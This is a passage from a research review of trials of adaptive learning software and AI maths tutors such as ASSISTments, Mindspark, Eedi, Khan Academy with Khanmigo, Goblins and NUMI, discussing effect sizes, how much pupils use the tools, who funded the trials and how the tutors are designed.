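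Neil Heffernan, who developed ASSISTments at WPI, misdescribed this result. The institute quoted him as saying that pupils using the tool "scored approximately 75 percent higher" than others. The figure probably comes from a different estimate of the effect, 0.22 SD, which is about three quarters of the 0.30 SD that American seventh-graders typically gain in a year. Three quarters of a year's extra progress is a large effect, but it raises a pupil's score by far less than 75 percent.

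In a second trial, in North Carolina, researchers tried to repeat the result among pupils more representative of the country (93 percent of the Maine pupils were white). They randomly assigned 63 schools, and teachers in 32 of them spent a year learning to use ASSISTments before the evaluation year, 2019–20. In March 2020 the pandemic closed the schools, and the state cancelled its tests. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support*, instead used the state test that the same pupils took at the end of eighth grade, a year after the programme ended. Pupils from the ASSISTments schools scored 0.10 SD higher.

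That is unusually good evidence of a lasting effect, because few trials of school software test pupils again a year later. About a third of the original 9,073 pupils had no eighth-grade score, but the share was almost the same in both groups. What Works Clearinghouse's *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025) gives the trial its top rating for study design.

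It is less clear who gained most. Feng and colleagues found that the tool helped non-white pupils, who had started with lower scores, more than white pupils. But WestEd (2024), the research organisation that ran the trial, found signs of larger gains for pupils who had started above the median, the opposite of the pattern in Maine, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Most of these pupils spent eighth grade learning remotely, which may have suited the stronger ones better.

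### Mindspark in Delhi and Rajasthan

Some of the largest effects come from India. In Delhi, researchers held a lottery for free places at after-school centres that used Mindspark, which places pupils with a diagnostic test. Muralidharan and Singh (2025) report in *Adapting for scale* that winning a place raised scores by 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi after four and a half months. De Barros and Ganimian give 0.59 and 0.36 SD for the same trial, which is consistent with an effect on the pupils who took part rather than on everyone who won a place.

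However, only 314 pupils won places, all from families that had asked for a place. The centres had their own staff and ran sessions on top of the school day, so some of the gain may have come from extra teaching time.

After working on the Delhi trial, Muralidharan and Singh tested whether Mindspark could work inside ordinary government schools. They randomly assigned 40 schools in Rajasthan to get a Mindspark lab and 40 to carry on as usual. The labs served about 6,500 pupils in grades one to eight. Each class had six lab periods a week in place of lessons, three for maths and three for Hindi. In the middle grades, these periods equalled 40 to 50 percent of the usual time for maths and Hindi, though some replaced lessons in other subjects.

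The schools could not afford a computer for every pupil, so some pupils shared one with a classmate at a similar level. The regular teacher came to the lab, and an assistant earning about $150 a month looked after the computers and helped pupils log in.

The researchers compiled their tests from outside sources, with questions easy enough for pupils who were years behind. After 18 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools were 0.22 SD ahead in maths and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi of pupils in the comparison schools, who had gained 0.47 SD and 0.31 SD. Mindspark therefore increased progress by about half in maths and two thirds in Hindi, without lengthening the school day. Gains were about equal for girls and boys, for richer and poorer pupils, and for pupils with high and low starting scores. In maths the effect was 0.15 SD in primary grades and 0.25 SD in middle grades, a difference that could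 be due to chance.

Pupils in the Mindspark schools did no better in their school exams, and the same had happened in Delhi. Those exams test the syllabus for the pupil's grade, and a sixth-grader who has moved from second-grade to fourth-grade arithmetic may still get almost all of the exam wrong. The labs also left less time for lessons on the syllabus, and teachers said they responded by covering it faster and cutting revision.

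In the third year, each school had to share a lab assistant with two or three others. Pupils used Mindspark less, and the estimated effect was positive but smaller, though that year's estimate does not come from a clean randomised comparison. According to J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*, use later recovered, and by 2024–25 the platform was running in more than 2,200 government schools in thirteen states, with over 266,000 pupils.

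### Maths-Whizz

The largest trial in England tested Maths-Whizz, an adaptive practice platform with game-like features. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) covers 63 schools and 10,369 pupils in Years 2 to 5, mostly aged six to ten. The schools encouraged pupils to use the platform for 45 to 60 minutes a week in addition to their normal maths lessons.

Every school had the software, but only for some of its year groups. For instance, half of the schools might use it in Years 2 and 4, with Years 3 and 5 as the comparison, and the other half would do the opposite. This makes it easier to recruit schools, because they all get the software. The drawback is that teachers in the comparison years may pick up ideas from colleagues who use it, which would make the software look less effective than it is.

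On a standardised maths test, pupils who used Maths-Whizz made one month's additional progress on average, and those eligible for free school meals made two months'. Pupils also reported slightly more enjoyment of maths and confidence in it. One month is a modest effect, probably less than 0.1 SD, since the English scale for converting effect sizes into months counts 0.17 SD as about two months. Unlike the gain in Rajasthan, this one came with extra practice time.

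### Eedi

Eedi, a British company, builds its platform on diagnostic questions. Pupils answer them in class or as homework, and the teacher sees which misconceptions are common. Eedi commissioned two trials of the platform without its AI tutor, and an outside firm, WhatWorked Education, analysed the results.

The longer trial started in 2023 with about 3,450 pupils aged 11 and 12 in 20 schools. The comparison was demanding because 89 percent of teachers in the comparison group already used other maths software. Craig Barton, who helped to build the platform, writes in Eedi's *AI in Education #7* that the two groups did not clearly differ after six months. The effect of being assigned to the platform was then 0.17 SD at 12 months, 0.46 SD at 18 months and 0.30 SD at 24 months. In its first announcement, Eedi called the 12-month result statistically significant and said that pupils who started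 below the median had gained 0.23 SD. Eedi later reported a p-value of 0.053 for the 12-month result, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The 24-month result is weaker than it looks because only nine schools and 1,192 pupils were left by then. Eedi says that 81 percent of the comparison schools and 62.5 percent of its own had dropped out since the random draw. Those percentages fit a draw of 16 schools for each side, which would leave six schools with Eedi and three without. Kirk Vanacore, a researcher named by Eedi, found that the remaining groups still had similar starting scores. But schools that stay in a study for two years may differ in ways that a test does not measure, and one unusually good or bad maths department among three comparison schools could shift the average a lot.

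Eedi also overstates its results for the pupils who used it most. At 24 months it reports an effect of 0.48 SD for those who answered at least 240 questions and 0.84 SD for those who answered at least 400, and it interprets this as a sign that more use brings larger gains. Both figures are effects on participants, derived from the same effect of assignment. About 60 percent of pupils reached 240 questions and 39 percent reached 400, and dividing 0.30 SD by those shares gives 0.50 and 0.77. The smaller share produces the larger figure whether or not extra questions help. The method also assumes that pupils below the cut-off gained nothing, so a pupil who answered 300 questions counts as having gained about half an SD in one calculation and nothing in the other.

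Eedi's other trial lasted one year and randomly assigned classes instead of schools. The effect was 0.10 SD, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.24, which is not statistically significant. The company blames the way teachers used the platform. It had recruited schools with no maths software to get a clean comparison, and many of them disliked such software. Two thirds of the teachers used Eedi only for homework, so they did not act on pupils' answers in lessons, and 71 percent said pupils' access to devices and the internet at home was a problem.

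Eedi deserves credit for publishing the result, and its explanation may be correct, but the company arrived at it after seeing the data. The two trials also hardly disagree. At 12 months, the longer trial found an effect of 0.17 SD with a margin of error from 0 to 0.34, which covers most of the shorter trial's range. Together, the trials suggest a gain of between 0.10 and 0.17 SD after one year, and a less certain, possibly larger gain after two.

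### Why the gains are larger where lessons fit badly

In Rajasthan, pupils surprisingly learned more even though they gave up lessons for the software. Muralidharan and Singh attribute this to lessons that followed the eighth-grade textbook, which was too advanced for most of the class, so an hour of that teaching was easy to improve on. On Mindspark's diagnostic test, the average eighth-grader in those schools was at about a fourth-grade level in maths, and eighth-graders ranged from second-grade to eighth-grade level. Most of the variation was within classrooms.

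The comparison groups support this account. De Barros and Ganimian note that in Delhi, pupils in the bottom third who did not win a place made no measurable progress in four and a half months. They also describe an older Indian program that raised scores considerably in government schools in Gujarat but had no effect in a well-run network of schools in the same state, where ordinary teaching was good and the software had less to add.

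Matching pupils to their level does not explain all of Mindspark's effect. De Barros and Ganimian tested the platform with and without this matching and could rule out an average benefit from it above 0.13 SD, well below Mindspark's effect in Delhi. Matching may help more when pupils are further behind than those in this trial, but immediate feedback and practice time could still account for a good part of Mindspark's effect.

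Software may not help even where lessons are poor. Muralidharan and Singh list several cases in which schools replaced teaching with computers and pupils gained nothing, including a large trial of Khan Academy in Brazil. In Pakistan, a programme built on video lessons raised scores only where it also trained and involved teachers. The Rajasthan labs kept the teacher in the room and paid someone to maintain the computers.

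Software has less room to help in richer countries, where most pupils are nearer to the level of their lessons and the comparison group often has practice software already, as in Eedi's longer trial and in Tennessee. American trials may also understate gains, because they often use grade-level tests, which would miss progress on earlier material just as the Indian school exams did. Within the United States, the weakest pupils do not reliably gain most. They did in Maine, but Oreopoulos and Low cite recent work on Khan Academy in which an hour of practice seemed to do less for weaker pupils than for others.

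### Who paid for the trials

Public money and charities paid for most of these studies, but developers had some part in nearly all of them.

| Trial | Paid for by | Run by | Developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Tutor, seven US states | US Department of Education, $6.0 million | RAND | Supplied the course and its usual support |
| ASSISTments, Maine | US Department of Education, $3.5 million | SRI, with the University of Maine | Supplied the tool and the teacher training |
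| ASSISTments, North Carolina | US Department of Education, $3.3 million, with help from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation | WestEd | Two developers co-wrote a report on the results |
| Mindspark, Rajasthan | UK and Australian governments and the Gates Foundation, through a research programme | Muralidharan and Singh, both university economists | Picked out the 80 schools and set up the labs |
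| Maths-Whizz, England | Education Endowment Foundation, a charity | National Foundation for Educational Research | Supplied the platform |
| Eedi, two UK trials | Eedi | WhatWorked Education | Commissioned both trials and announced the results |

Eedi is the only company that funded a trial in the table, and the 24-month figure from its longer trial is the table's highest final result. The loss of schools is a better reason to doubt that figure than the source of funding, since Eedi also published a result that was not significant. The more common problem is that the same researchers have repeatedly studied the same product. Mingyu Feng worked on both ASSISTments trials, and Muralidharan and Singh worked on both Mindspark trials. They used independent tests, and several of the studies registered their plans in advance, which limits how much the researchers' hopes could shape the analysis.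 A trial by a team with no earlier stake in either platform would still be useful.

### Schools organised around the software

Some schools have reorganised the whole day around adaptive software. The evidence on these schools is weaker because most of it comes from schools that chose the model rather than from random assignment.

RAND carried out the best-known studies, with funding from the Gates Foundation, which also supported many of the schools. In 2015 its researchers reported on about 11,000 pupils in 62 schools that had adopted "personalised learning", a loose term for individual plans, progress at the pupil's own pace and flexible timetables, usually with software. Over two years these pupils gained 0.27 SD more in maths and 0.19 SD more in reading than pupils elsewhere with similar starting scores. A 2017 RAND study of 40 such schools found much smaller gains of about 3 percentile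 points in each subject, and only the maths gain was statistically significant. Most of these schools were charter schools, which families have to choose, so their pupils may have differed from the comparison pupils in ways that starting scores don't capture. The schools had also changed so many things at once that nobody could tell how much the software contributed.

Teach to One, a maths programme for middle schools, gives each pupil a new timetable every day that mixes teacher-led lessons, group work and software. A 2019 evaluation in five schools in Elizabeth, New Jersey, found no significant effect on state test scores. Another report that year, on 14 schools, found that pupils progressed faster than the national average, but it had no comparison group. Summit Learning, a platform that a Californian charter school network built with help from Facebook engineers, spread to hundreds of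 American schools without a randomised trial. Harvard researchers designed a rigorous evaluation, but Summit decided not to go ahead with it.

The most ambitious claims now come from Alpha School, a for-profit company with more than 15 schools in the United States. Its students cover reading, maths and other subjects in two hours a day with AI software, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI schools are multiplying, but the promise of AI tutoring is complicated*. They spend much of the rest of the day in workshops on subjects such as public speaking and entrepreneurship, under "guides" who need not be licensed teachers. Some parents at schools of this type pay $40,000 to $75,000 a year.

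Alpha says its pupils progress at least twice as fast as average on a widely used standardised test. For a seventh-grader, that would mean about 0.30 SD of extra progress a year, roughly as much as the average human tutoring programme adds and well above what most of the platforms here achieved in a year. These are the company's own figures, and they compare its pupils with the national average. Those pupils come from families who could afford the fees and wanted this kind of school, so they might well progress quickly anywhere.

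The trials of practice platforms do not settle whether Alpha's model works. The Rajasthan trial replaced the most lesson time, but the software took up at most half of the time for maths and Hindi, and the regular teacher was present. A fair test of Alpha's model would compare applicants admitted by lottery with those turned away, as the Delhi trial did, and would use scores from a test that the company does not run.

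## How much pupils use the software

In most of the trials above, schools set aside time for the software. Many other schools buy licences but leave the amount of practice to teachers and pupils, and their pupils use the software far less. About 200,000 American pupils in districts that licensed a Khan Academy maths programme used it for an average of about six hours a year, compared with 33 hours for the median pupil in the first year of the Cognitive Tutor trial.

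*Coasting Through Class* (2026), a paper on pupils who avoid practice during individual seatwork, describes the steps from scheduled time to test scores. Scheduled time lets pupils practise, practice lets them complete problems, and completing problems builds mastery. Pupils can miss out at any step, for instance when a class skips its session or a pupil logs in and does nothing.

### The five percent problem

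Laurence Holt described the gap between access and use in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). Studies of four widely used maths platforms had reported effects of 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL, but only for pupils who used the platform as its makers recommended. For Khan Academy that meant at least 30 minutes a week, which 4.7 percent of the pupils in the study did. According to Holt, the share was similarly low for the other platforms, and reports usually put it in a footnote or left it out.

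If 4.7 percent of pupils gained 0.26 SD and the rest gained nothing, the average gain for a district would be 0.012 SD, too small to notice in its test results. Schools can still buy the software because of the 0.26 figure. Federal rules for Title I money, which goes to schools with many poor pupils, call for evidence from at least 300 pupils but do not specify what share of all users those pupils must make up.

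The pupils who practise most are sometimes the ones who need it least. Holt cites a 2022 study of the platform Zearn in Washington, DC, which found that the heaviest users were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in richer areas. The Khan Academy study found no such pattern. The software's design may also put off weaker pupils. Stacy Marple, a WestEd researcher, watched a seventh-grader click each possible answer in turn because she did not understand an instruction to "isolate the variable", and the program gave her no way to look the word up. Another program had videos for pupils who were stuck, but it counted watching one as a hint and deducted points, so few pupils watched them.

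### Why heavy users look better than the software makes them

Suppose 50 of 1,000 pupils practise on the software for 30 minutes a week, while the other 950 barely log in. Both groups start the year with the same average score. The 50 pupils' parents check their homework, which alone would put them 3 points ahead by spring, and the software adds 2 points. If the other pupils average 60, the heavy users average 65. With a standard deviation of 20, the gap is 0.25 SD, but the software caused only 0.10 SD of it. Matching pupils on their autumn scores would not separate the two effects, because the groups started level and the parents' help came during the year.

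The Khan Academy figure of 0.26 SD came from a comparison of this kind, covering more than 180,000 pupils in grades three to eight during the pandemic year of 2020–21. NWEA, the testing organisation that developed the programme with Khan Academy, announced the result in *Students Who Use Math Tool for 30 Minutes per Week* (2022). According to the Fordham Institute's *Accelerating math achievement through customized practice*, the heaviest users progressed 0.26 SD more than similar pupils who practised for less than 15 minutes a week. The researchers found few signs that keener pupils had chosen to use the programme more, and they adjusted for other differences. In a later, better-designed study of the same programme, the estimated effect of 30 minutes a week was about a third as large.

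### What an hour of Khan Academy is worth

Eames and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, followed more than 200,000 pupils for three years in districts that had licensed the programme. They used differences in how much the same teacher's classes practised from year to year, and pupils' moves between classes with different practice habits, instead of randomising.

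Bogdan Yamkovenko, who leads research on effectiveness at Khan Academy and co-wrote the study, explains the method in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*. In place of each pupil's own practice time, the researchers used the average for the rest of the class. A pupil who becomes keen on maths therefore does not count as a heavy user unless the rest of the class practises more. The researchers also compared each pupil and each teacher with themselves in other years, which removes differences that stay constant, such as a pupil's general ability or a teacher's style.

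One remaining danger is that a teacher may practise more with a class in the same year that something else improves. The researchers checked for this in three ways. Teachers in the same school tended to change their use together, which suggests that school policy drove the changes. If teaching had improved generally, reading scores would also have risen with maths practice, but they did not. Using the school average instead of the class average gave much the same result. None of these checks would catch a change confined to maths, such as a new textbook introduced along with more Khan Academy time. Two of the five authors work for Khan Academy, and a third, Emma Brunskill of Stanford, sits on its research advisory board.

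Compared with no practice, 6.6 hours a year raised maths scores by 0.031 SD, or about 0.0047 SD per hour. The relation was roughly linear, so 30 minutes a week over a 36-week school year (18 hours) would raise scores by about 0.085 SD.

| Practice per week | Hours in 36 weeks | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 | 0.014 SD |
| 11 minutes | 6.6 | 0.031 SD |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 0.085 SD |
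| 50 minutes | 30 | 0.14 SD |

The data cover about 0 to 30 hours of use a year, so the table should stop there. At this rate, matching the 0.3 SD of human tutoring would take about 64 hours, and nobody knows whether gains continue at the same rate for that long. To get the earlier study's 0.26 SD, the heaviest users would have had to practise about 55 hours more than the lightest users, or an hour and a half more every week. Some may have done so, but most of the 0.26 SD more likely came from existing differences between the pupils.

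An hour on Khan Academy seems to add about twice as much to pupils' maths attainment as an hour of ordinary teaching. A ten-year-old gains 0.40 SD or less in a school year. With an hour of maths a day for 180 days, that is about 0.002 SD per lesson, even if pupils learn all their maths in lessons. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the total gain from the software is small mainly because pupils practise so little.

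The data showed no minimum amount of practice below which pupils gain nothing, although Brunskill had expected one, as she says in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026). This makes the five percent problem slightly less serious, since the other 95 percent do gain something, but a class that practises for five minutes a week can expect a gain of only 0.014 SD.

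### Why weaker pupils gain less

Eames and colleagues found that higher-achieving pupils gained most, partly because they practised for longer and got through more skills. When the researchers counted skills mastered instead of hours, stronger and weaker pupils gained more equally. Brunskill therefore advises teachers to monitor pupils' progress rather than the time they spend practising.

Earlier work fits this explanation. *Coasting Through Class* cites an analysis by Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues of 27 datasets, from primary school to college. It found that learners started from very different levels but improved at similar rates with each productive opportunity to practise. If that is right, a weaker pupil learns about as much as a stronger one from each problem, but does fewer problems in an hour or spends more of the hour stuck. Extra minutes alone would then widen the gap between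 them.

### Two trials of a reading platform

Young children may use software even less than older ones, including when adults schedule the time. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of a reading platform in American elementary schools. The paper does not name the platform, which appears to be Amira, an animated tutor that records children reading aloud. Susanna Loeb, a co-author, discussed the low take-up of AI tutors in an LA School Report article largely about Amira, *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*.

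All the children were supposed to use the platform in at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Each child was randomly assigned to work alone or in a small group with a human tutor. The tutors did not teach reading. They checked in with the children for about ten minutes, gave them 15 minutes on the platform and finished with a short reflection. In the first district, 174 pupils in grades one to five took part in after-school programmes, and the programme staff were the tutors. In the second, 181 pupils in grades one to three took part during the school day, and the tutors were middle school pupils who did well in English.

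| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils working alone who ever used the platform | 61 percent | 53 percent |
| Average use when working alone | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Extra use with a human tutor | 1.0 minutes a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
| Extra stories read with a human tutor | 0.20 a week | 0.92 a week |
| Effect of the human tutor on reading scores | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

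The platform's provider says that pupils typically start to benefit at about 30 minutes a week. In trials that ran for 14 to 31 weeks, children working alone used it in only about four of those weeks. Those who used it at all tended to be better readers and were less likely to have special educational needs, although some teachers may have kept particular children off it.

The human tutors raised the number of stories read by 71 percent in one district and 80 percent in the other, although their groups had half as much platform time in each session. But these increases were from a very low base, and came to only about 22 extra minutes over the whole trial in the first district and 98 in the second. Neither trial found a statistically significant effect on reading, and both were far too small to detect the effect of so little practice. In the second district the margin of error ran from about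 −0.41 to 0.15 SD. If an hour of reading practice raised reading scores as much as an hour of Khan Academy raises maths scores, 98 minutes would add less than 0.01 SD. The trials also had no group without the platform, so they cannot show whether Amira teaches reading to children who use it properly.

Usage depended more on the school than on whether children had a tutor. In the second district, children working alone averaged 3 minutes a week at one school and 18 at the other, a gap several times the effect of adding a tutor. The 18-minute average comes from only 13 children, but the tutored group at the same school averaged 27 minutes, close to the recommended amount.

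Amira's chief executive, Mark Angel, defended the product by citing repeated independent studies with positive results. One mother in New Mexico told LA School Report that her son looked at the screen once and refused to start.

### Goblins in Arizona

The Goblins study reports much wider use. Goblins is a maths website with an AI tutor that pupils can type to, talk to, or work with on a virtual whiteboard. About 6,000 middle school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. Accelerate, a non-profit that also paid for the reading trials, commissioned the evaluation as one of a set covering about 21,000 pupils in fourteen states. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Accelerate promises to publish every result, including disappointing ones, and says that districts and companies agreed to be evaluated before they knew the results.

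In a study led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, pupils who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher on a standardised maths test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Accelerate equated this difference to three more months of learning. Half of the pupils reached two problems a week.

The Goblins study did not assign pupils at random, and its result of 0.11 SD is large for the time pupils spent on the software. Goblins says that two problems take about five minutes, so doing two a week comes to about three hours a year. On Khan Academy, three hours would bring 0.014 SD, an eighth of the Goblins result. Many of the regular users did more than this minimum, but only 6 percent of all the pupils reached half an hour a week, and even that would bring only 0.085 SD on Khan Academy. Either pupils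 learn several times as much per minute on Goblins as on Khan Academy, or a good part of the 0.11 SD reflects which pupils and teachers used Goblins regularly. The second explanation is more likely until a randomised trial, which Accelerate hopes to commission, shows otherwise.

The evidence that many pupils used Goblins is stronger than the evidence that it improved their learning, because the researchers could count use directly. But two problems a week is a low threshold. Few pupils met the usual standard of 30 minutes a week, so Goblins shares the "five percent problem" of other platforms.

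### What gets pupils to practise

How much pupils use the software seems to depend more on their teachers and schools than on the pupils themselves. Holt cites a Harvard study of DreamBox that attributed differences in use mainly to teachers' and schools' practices. The Khan Academy data and the reading trials suggest the same.

The strongest evidence on how to raise use comes from India. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, studied 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, all of which had Khan Academy. Randomly chosen schools also got a person whose only job was to support its use. This person kept the internet running, set up pupils' accounts, protected the weekly practice time, supervised the sessions, agreed content with the teachers and monitored progress. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes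 a week, and maths scores rose by almost half an SD in 31 weeks.

The extra practice came to about 21 hours, which would produce a gain of only 0.10 SD at the American rate of 0.0047 SD per hour. The actual gain per hour was about five times higher, so the American rate does not hold everywhere. Indian pupils may gain more from practice because, as in Rajasthan, lessons are often far above their level. The supervisor probably also helped pupils use their practice time better. The trial introduced the supervisor and the protected time together, so it cannot separate their effects.

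Coaching the regular teachers is another way to raise use. Oreopoulos and other colleagues tested weekly coaching on Khan Academy with 1,130 pupils in Nashville and 10,979 in Arlington, Texas, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning*. The statistically significant effects of being assigned to coaching ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 SD and were concentrated in classes that averaged at least 35 minutes a week. Seventh- and eighth-graders gained nothing. According to an Overdeck Family Foundation summary, the researchers' explanation is that most of these older pupils never reached the 50 minutes a week at which gains became likely. Eames and colleagues found no such threshold. The apparent threshold here may not reflect the effect of practice time, because classes were not randomly assigned to practise for a given time, and teachers who manage 35 minutes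 a week may be better in other ways.

Pupils may also practise more when their teachers assign the problems. Goblins let teachers choose the problems or upload their own, and ASSISTments, which had good results in Maine from modest amounts of homework, works the same way. No randomised trial has tested this feature by itself.

Liu suspects that speech also helped. Pupils could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish and six other languages, and Goblins seemed to reach English learners and pupils with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. The idea is plausible but untested, and speech is clearly not enough by itself, since Amira also listens to children. Pupils may also leave an optional feature unused even in sessions set aside for the software. Oreopoulos and Low report that the median pupil in the Tennessee trial messaged Khanmigo on only about a third of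 practice days.

Setting aside lesson time for the software does not guarantee learning either. In the Brazilian trial reported in *Are Public Schools Ready to Integrate Math Classes with Khan Academy?* (Ferman, Finamor and Lima, 2020), teachers took their classes to a computer lab once a week to use Khan Academy in place of a normal maths lesson. Pupils' attitudes to maths improved, but there was no average gain in learning.

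Holt suggests that districts pay developers only for the time pupils spend using the software, or for growth in achievement. Paying by the minute would reward developers even when pupils are logged in but idle. Paying for skills mastered would fit Brunskill's advice better, provided pupils had not copied the answers from a chatbot.

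## What a conversational AI tutor adds to practice

Makers of AI tutors hope that pupils will learn more from each minute of practice if the tutor responds to their own mistakes instead of giving a fixed hint. The best evidence comes from two trials in Hamilton County, Tennessee. One gave pupils Khanmigo for two school years, and the other compared the same practice software with and without an AI tutor in a single lesson.

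### The parts of an AI tutor

The replies come from a large language model. Makers of tutors usually rent a general one from an AI company, as Khan Academy did when it launched Khanmigo on OpenAI's GPT-4. The model works only from the text that the software sends it, so before each reply the software puts together:

- the teaching instructions, which the pupil never sees, such as to keep replies short, ask one question at a time and never state the final answer
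- the problem on the screen and its worked solution
- the pupil's wrong answer
- the conversation so far

For the pupil who entered 4/10 for 3/4 + 1/6, the software would send the model both that answer and the correct solution (9/12 + 2/12 = 11/12). The model can then match the 4 to 3 + 1 and the 10 to 4 + 6, and ask the pupil about adding the denominators. Without the solution, the model would have to solve the problem first, and any mistake would carry over into its advice.

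*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, NUMI, in unusual detail. NUMI is a maths practice platform that current and recent students at the University of Toronto built for research, with a tutor in a panel beside each problem. Several sets of instructions, each with one job, handle a single message. The first sorts the pupil's message by type. A message that suggests a crisis gets a fixed reply with a helpline, an off-topic one gets a reminder to return to the problem, and frustration, swearing and demands for the answer each have their own response. Another set drafts a reply. A "critic" then scores the draft for correctness, usefulness and maths formatting, and an "improver" rewrites weak drafts before the pupil sees the reply. When the pupil answers one of the tutor's questions, a "validator" marks the answer against the steps of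 the worked solution.

Makers also choose when the conversation starts. For most of the Khanmigo trial, pupils had to click a chat icon or a ready-made prompt to start one. NUMI's tutor offers help at three points. Before a first attempt, a pupil can press a button to choose between two first steps, one of them based on a common misconception. After a wrong answer, the tutor automatically starts a walk-through, names the likely misconception and asks a question at each step. Once the worked solution appears, the pupil can select any step to see an explanation of the idea behind it.

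Tutors also differ in whether they give answers. Khanmigo withholds them. NUMI's chat never states the final answer, but pupils can open the worked solution on the same page. Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, gives a struggling pupil a hint first and then a worked solution (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, 2024). These rules are meant to keep pupils from offloading the work, but a pupil can still paste the problem into a general chatbot.

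### Errors and delays

Different mistakes often lead to the same wrong answer. A pupil who enters 10/12 for 3/4 + 1/6 may have slipped in multiplying and turned 3/4 into 8/12, or may have turned 1/6 into 1/12 by changing only the denominator. The first pupil needs to check a multiplication, while the second has not understood equivalent fractions. A tutor that receives only typed text cannot tell which mistake the pupil made without asking, because the working is on paper. If it names the wrong misconception, it explains a mistake the pupil did not make.

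Few figures show how often AI tutors make mistakes, because trials mostly report test scores and usage. Ler's *Balancing the Equation* describes a 2025 study of a physics feedback system that was wrong in about one case in five, although its designers had given it an expert's outline of a correct solution. The testers were Physics Olympiad participants, and they caught the errors in only two of 38 cases. A struggling 12-year-old would probably catch fewer. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial in which human tutors checked each message from a Google model trained for teaching. They approved 76.4 percent of the drafts after changing at most a character or two. The other drafts needed larger edits, though a tutor may rewrite a message for its tone as well as for an error.

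Both figures date from 2025, and models have become much better at maths since then. That should reduce mathematical errors, but it helps less when either of two mistakes could explain a pupil's answer. Ler also expects errors to become rarer but harder to notice, because the replies will sound just as confident.

NUMI's website ran slowly under heavy use during the first days of its experiment. This probably hurt pupils with the tutor more than those without it, because using the tutor requires exchanging messages. The tutor's estimated effects were somewhat larger on days when the site ran smoothly.

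### Two years of Khanmigo

Oreopoulos and Low ran their trial in the schools' existing 25- to 40-minute catch-up sessions, with groups of about four to eight pupils. Within each of the 18 middle schools, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in 2024–25 and 2025–26. The other grades kept their usual catch-up teaching. The trial began with 20 schools, but they left out one where staff had moved pupils between grades and one that lacked the staff to run the sessions. When they reconstructed the first school's groups and added them back, the result hardly changed.

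Pupils in the Khanmigo grades practised on Khan Academy for an average of 30 minutes a week, and pupils in the other grades hardly used it. Attendance was 94 percent in both groups, so the software replaced other catch-up work rather than adding to it. The 30-minute average includes pupils who had left the sessions. Those still attending in the second year practised for 45 minutes a week.

Oreopoulos and Low estimate the effect of assignment at 0.040 SD per term using the spread of scores among all pupils in the schools, or 0.050 SD using the narrower spread of the comparison group. Either figure amounts to about 1.3 places on a national scale of 100. The result is only just statistically significant, and a calculation designed for trials with few clusters gives a p-value of 0.051.

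The yearly results differ a good deal, but so does the amount of practice. The last two rows of the table show the hours of practice multiplied by two rates from the study of Khan Academy without an AI tutor: the average of 0.0047 SD per hour, and the 0.0086 SD per hour found in classes that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Practice per assigned pupil | 5.7 hours | 10.8 hours |
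| Effect of assignment | 0.020 SD | 0.084 SD |
| Effect on participants | 0.024 SD | 0.142 SD |
| Expected from practice alone, average rate | 0.027 SD | 0.051 SD |
| Expected from practice alone, most efficient classes | 0.049 SD | 0.093 SD |

In the first year, the measured effect was slightly below what practice alone would bring at the average rate. In the second year, it lay between the gains expected at the two rates. Practice could therefore explain the whole gain, but the margin of error for the second year runs from almost nothing to 0.16 SD, so Khanmigo could also have made a modest contribution. The comparison is also rough because the Tennessee practice replaced other maths teaching, from which pupils would have learned something.

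Practice was also linked to higher scores within the Khanmigo grades, where pupils who brought one more skill a week to proficiency scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. Pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo scored slightly higher too, but the link disappeared once Oreopoulos and Low controlled for the number of skills brought to proficiency. Neither the amount of chat nor the number of skills was randomised, so keener pupils may account for part of either pattern.

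It is unclear whether the programme improved between the two years, since the difference between the yearly effects could easily be due to chance. In a smaller group observed in both years, pupils new to the software in the second year gained 0.22 SD over pupils who never had it, while those in their second year with it gained 0.09 SD. The novelty may have worn off, but catch-up pupils who stay for two years are also an unusual group, and Oreopoulos and Low treat the finding as exploratory.

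Oreopoulos and Low registered Tennessee's annual maths test as a main outcome alongside MAP, the district's termly test, but the state results were still pending in their August 2026 paper. MAP scores determine which exercises Khan Academy gives a pupil, so the practice may fit MAP unusually well. The state test has no connection with the software, so the effect on it should be smaller if a good part of the gain on MAP came from that close fit.

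The district already staffed the sessions, so the only extra cost was the $15 yearly licence. The gain averaged 0.062 SD a year over both years, which works out at roughly $240 per SD. Human tutoring that cost $3,000 a pupil and raised scores by 0.3 SD would cost $10,000 per SD. But the tutored pupil would have gained about five times as much, and the $15 does not include the researchers' support for the schools.

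### What pupils wrote to Khanmigo

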